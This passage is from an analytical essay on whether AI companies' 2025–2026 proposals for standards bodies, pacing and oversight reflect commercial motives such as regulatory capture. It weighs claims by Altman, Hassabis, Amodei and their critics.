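At the Paris summit in February 2025, Hassabis said international rules seemed "very difficult for the world to do", and told Axios that the decline in cooperation on climate change "doesn't bode well". Seventeen months later, he proposed starting with one country, an idea Fortune (2026) called "certainly politically astute".

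Guterres is a useful comparison because he doesn't sell AI. His warnings grew stronger between 2023 and 2026, but he stopped asking for an agency by name, much as OpenAI did. He depends on governments, and the government of the country with the most important AI companies had rejected the idea. The advocates' shift to proposing more limited powers can therefore be explained without commercial motives, although the companies may still have had them.

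Politics under Trump cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman already wanted American leadership in AI. He told the Senate in May 2023 that the United States should act first. On 25 July 2024, six months before Trump returned to office, he argued in The Washington Post that the country had to stay ahead in AI to keep authoritarian governments from controlling it. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) described this as a contest between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI". GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also described an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Trump's return may have made Altman's preference for American leadership easier to act on.

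### The charge of commercial motive

One of critics' two main commercial objections is regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies want rules that keep out competitors. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find that process much harder.

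The proposals partly address this by exempting models below the frontier. But a small company would lose the exemption with its first frontier model, just as it became a serious rival. If a review cost $20 million per model, that would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, and 10% for a challenger with sales of $200 million. A fee based on revenue would largely solve this problem, though the challenger would still have to find lawyers to handle the review.

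The other objection is that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. The Next Web asked whether a body funded by the laboratories could ever be "the one to say stop".

Hassabis's answer was to give independent members a majority on the board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy thought this might not be enough. FINRA has a similar rule, yet people still worry that the public members' interests may shift over time and draw the board away from public priorities. The three also compared the funding to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when firms paid the agencies that graded their products. The comparison is imperfect, because those firms could switch to a more lenient agency, while a single standards body would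 have no competitor. But if membership is voluntary, a laboratory that dislikes a result can still leave and stop funding the body.

Altman told the Security Council on 23 September that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". The next day, news came out that the three companies planned a standards body without government oversight. They had asked for federal oversight first, but that does not explain why they preferred a private body instead of pressing governments harder or joining the 21 countries that had just asked for international oversight.

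#### New models in the same weeks

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of first calling for a slower pace. Altman replied that competition was "not a reason to make rash decisions". Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman had also said pacing does not mean stopping, and that he supported independent auditors and shared standards. Amodei promised to slow down as much as safety required.

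Those replies show that the releases need not be hypocritical, but they also make the promise hard to test. If pacing allows any release the company considers safe, no release can break the promise unless the company admits a mistake. An outside auditor with a published standard could make the promise testable, which is one reason the Accord's January deadline matters.

The models OpenAI did not release are better evidence of restraint. It paused training and testing in September, and later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A company interested only in sales would probably have released it. But the delay was short, as OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November,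 and a badly behaved product could also have driven customers away.

A shared limit is harder to interpret. It would reduce each company's sales, but it would also keep the companies in roughly their current order, which suits the leaders. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Their proposal does not make clear whether the limit would stop only the leaders, which would serve that aim by letting others catch up, or would also freeze research below their level, which would protect the leaders.

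Commercial interest helps to explain the timing of the companies' plans. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published detailed views on regulation during the same five weeks of June and July in which Washington twice restricted or delayed new models. A review with published tests and a 30-day limit would be easier to plan for than another overnight order. The companies could want that predictability for business reasons and still be right that someone should test the models.
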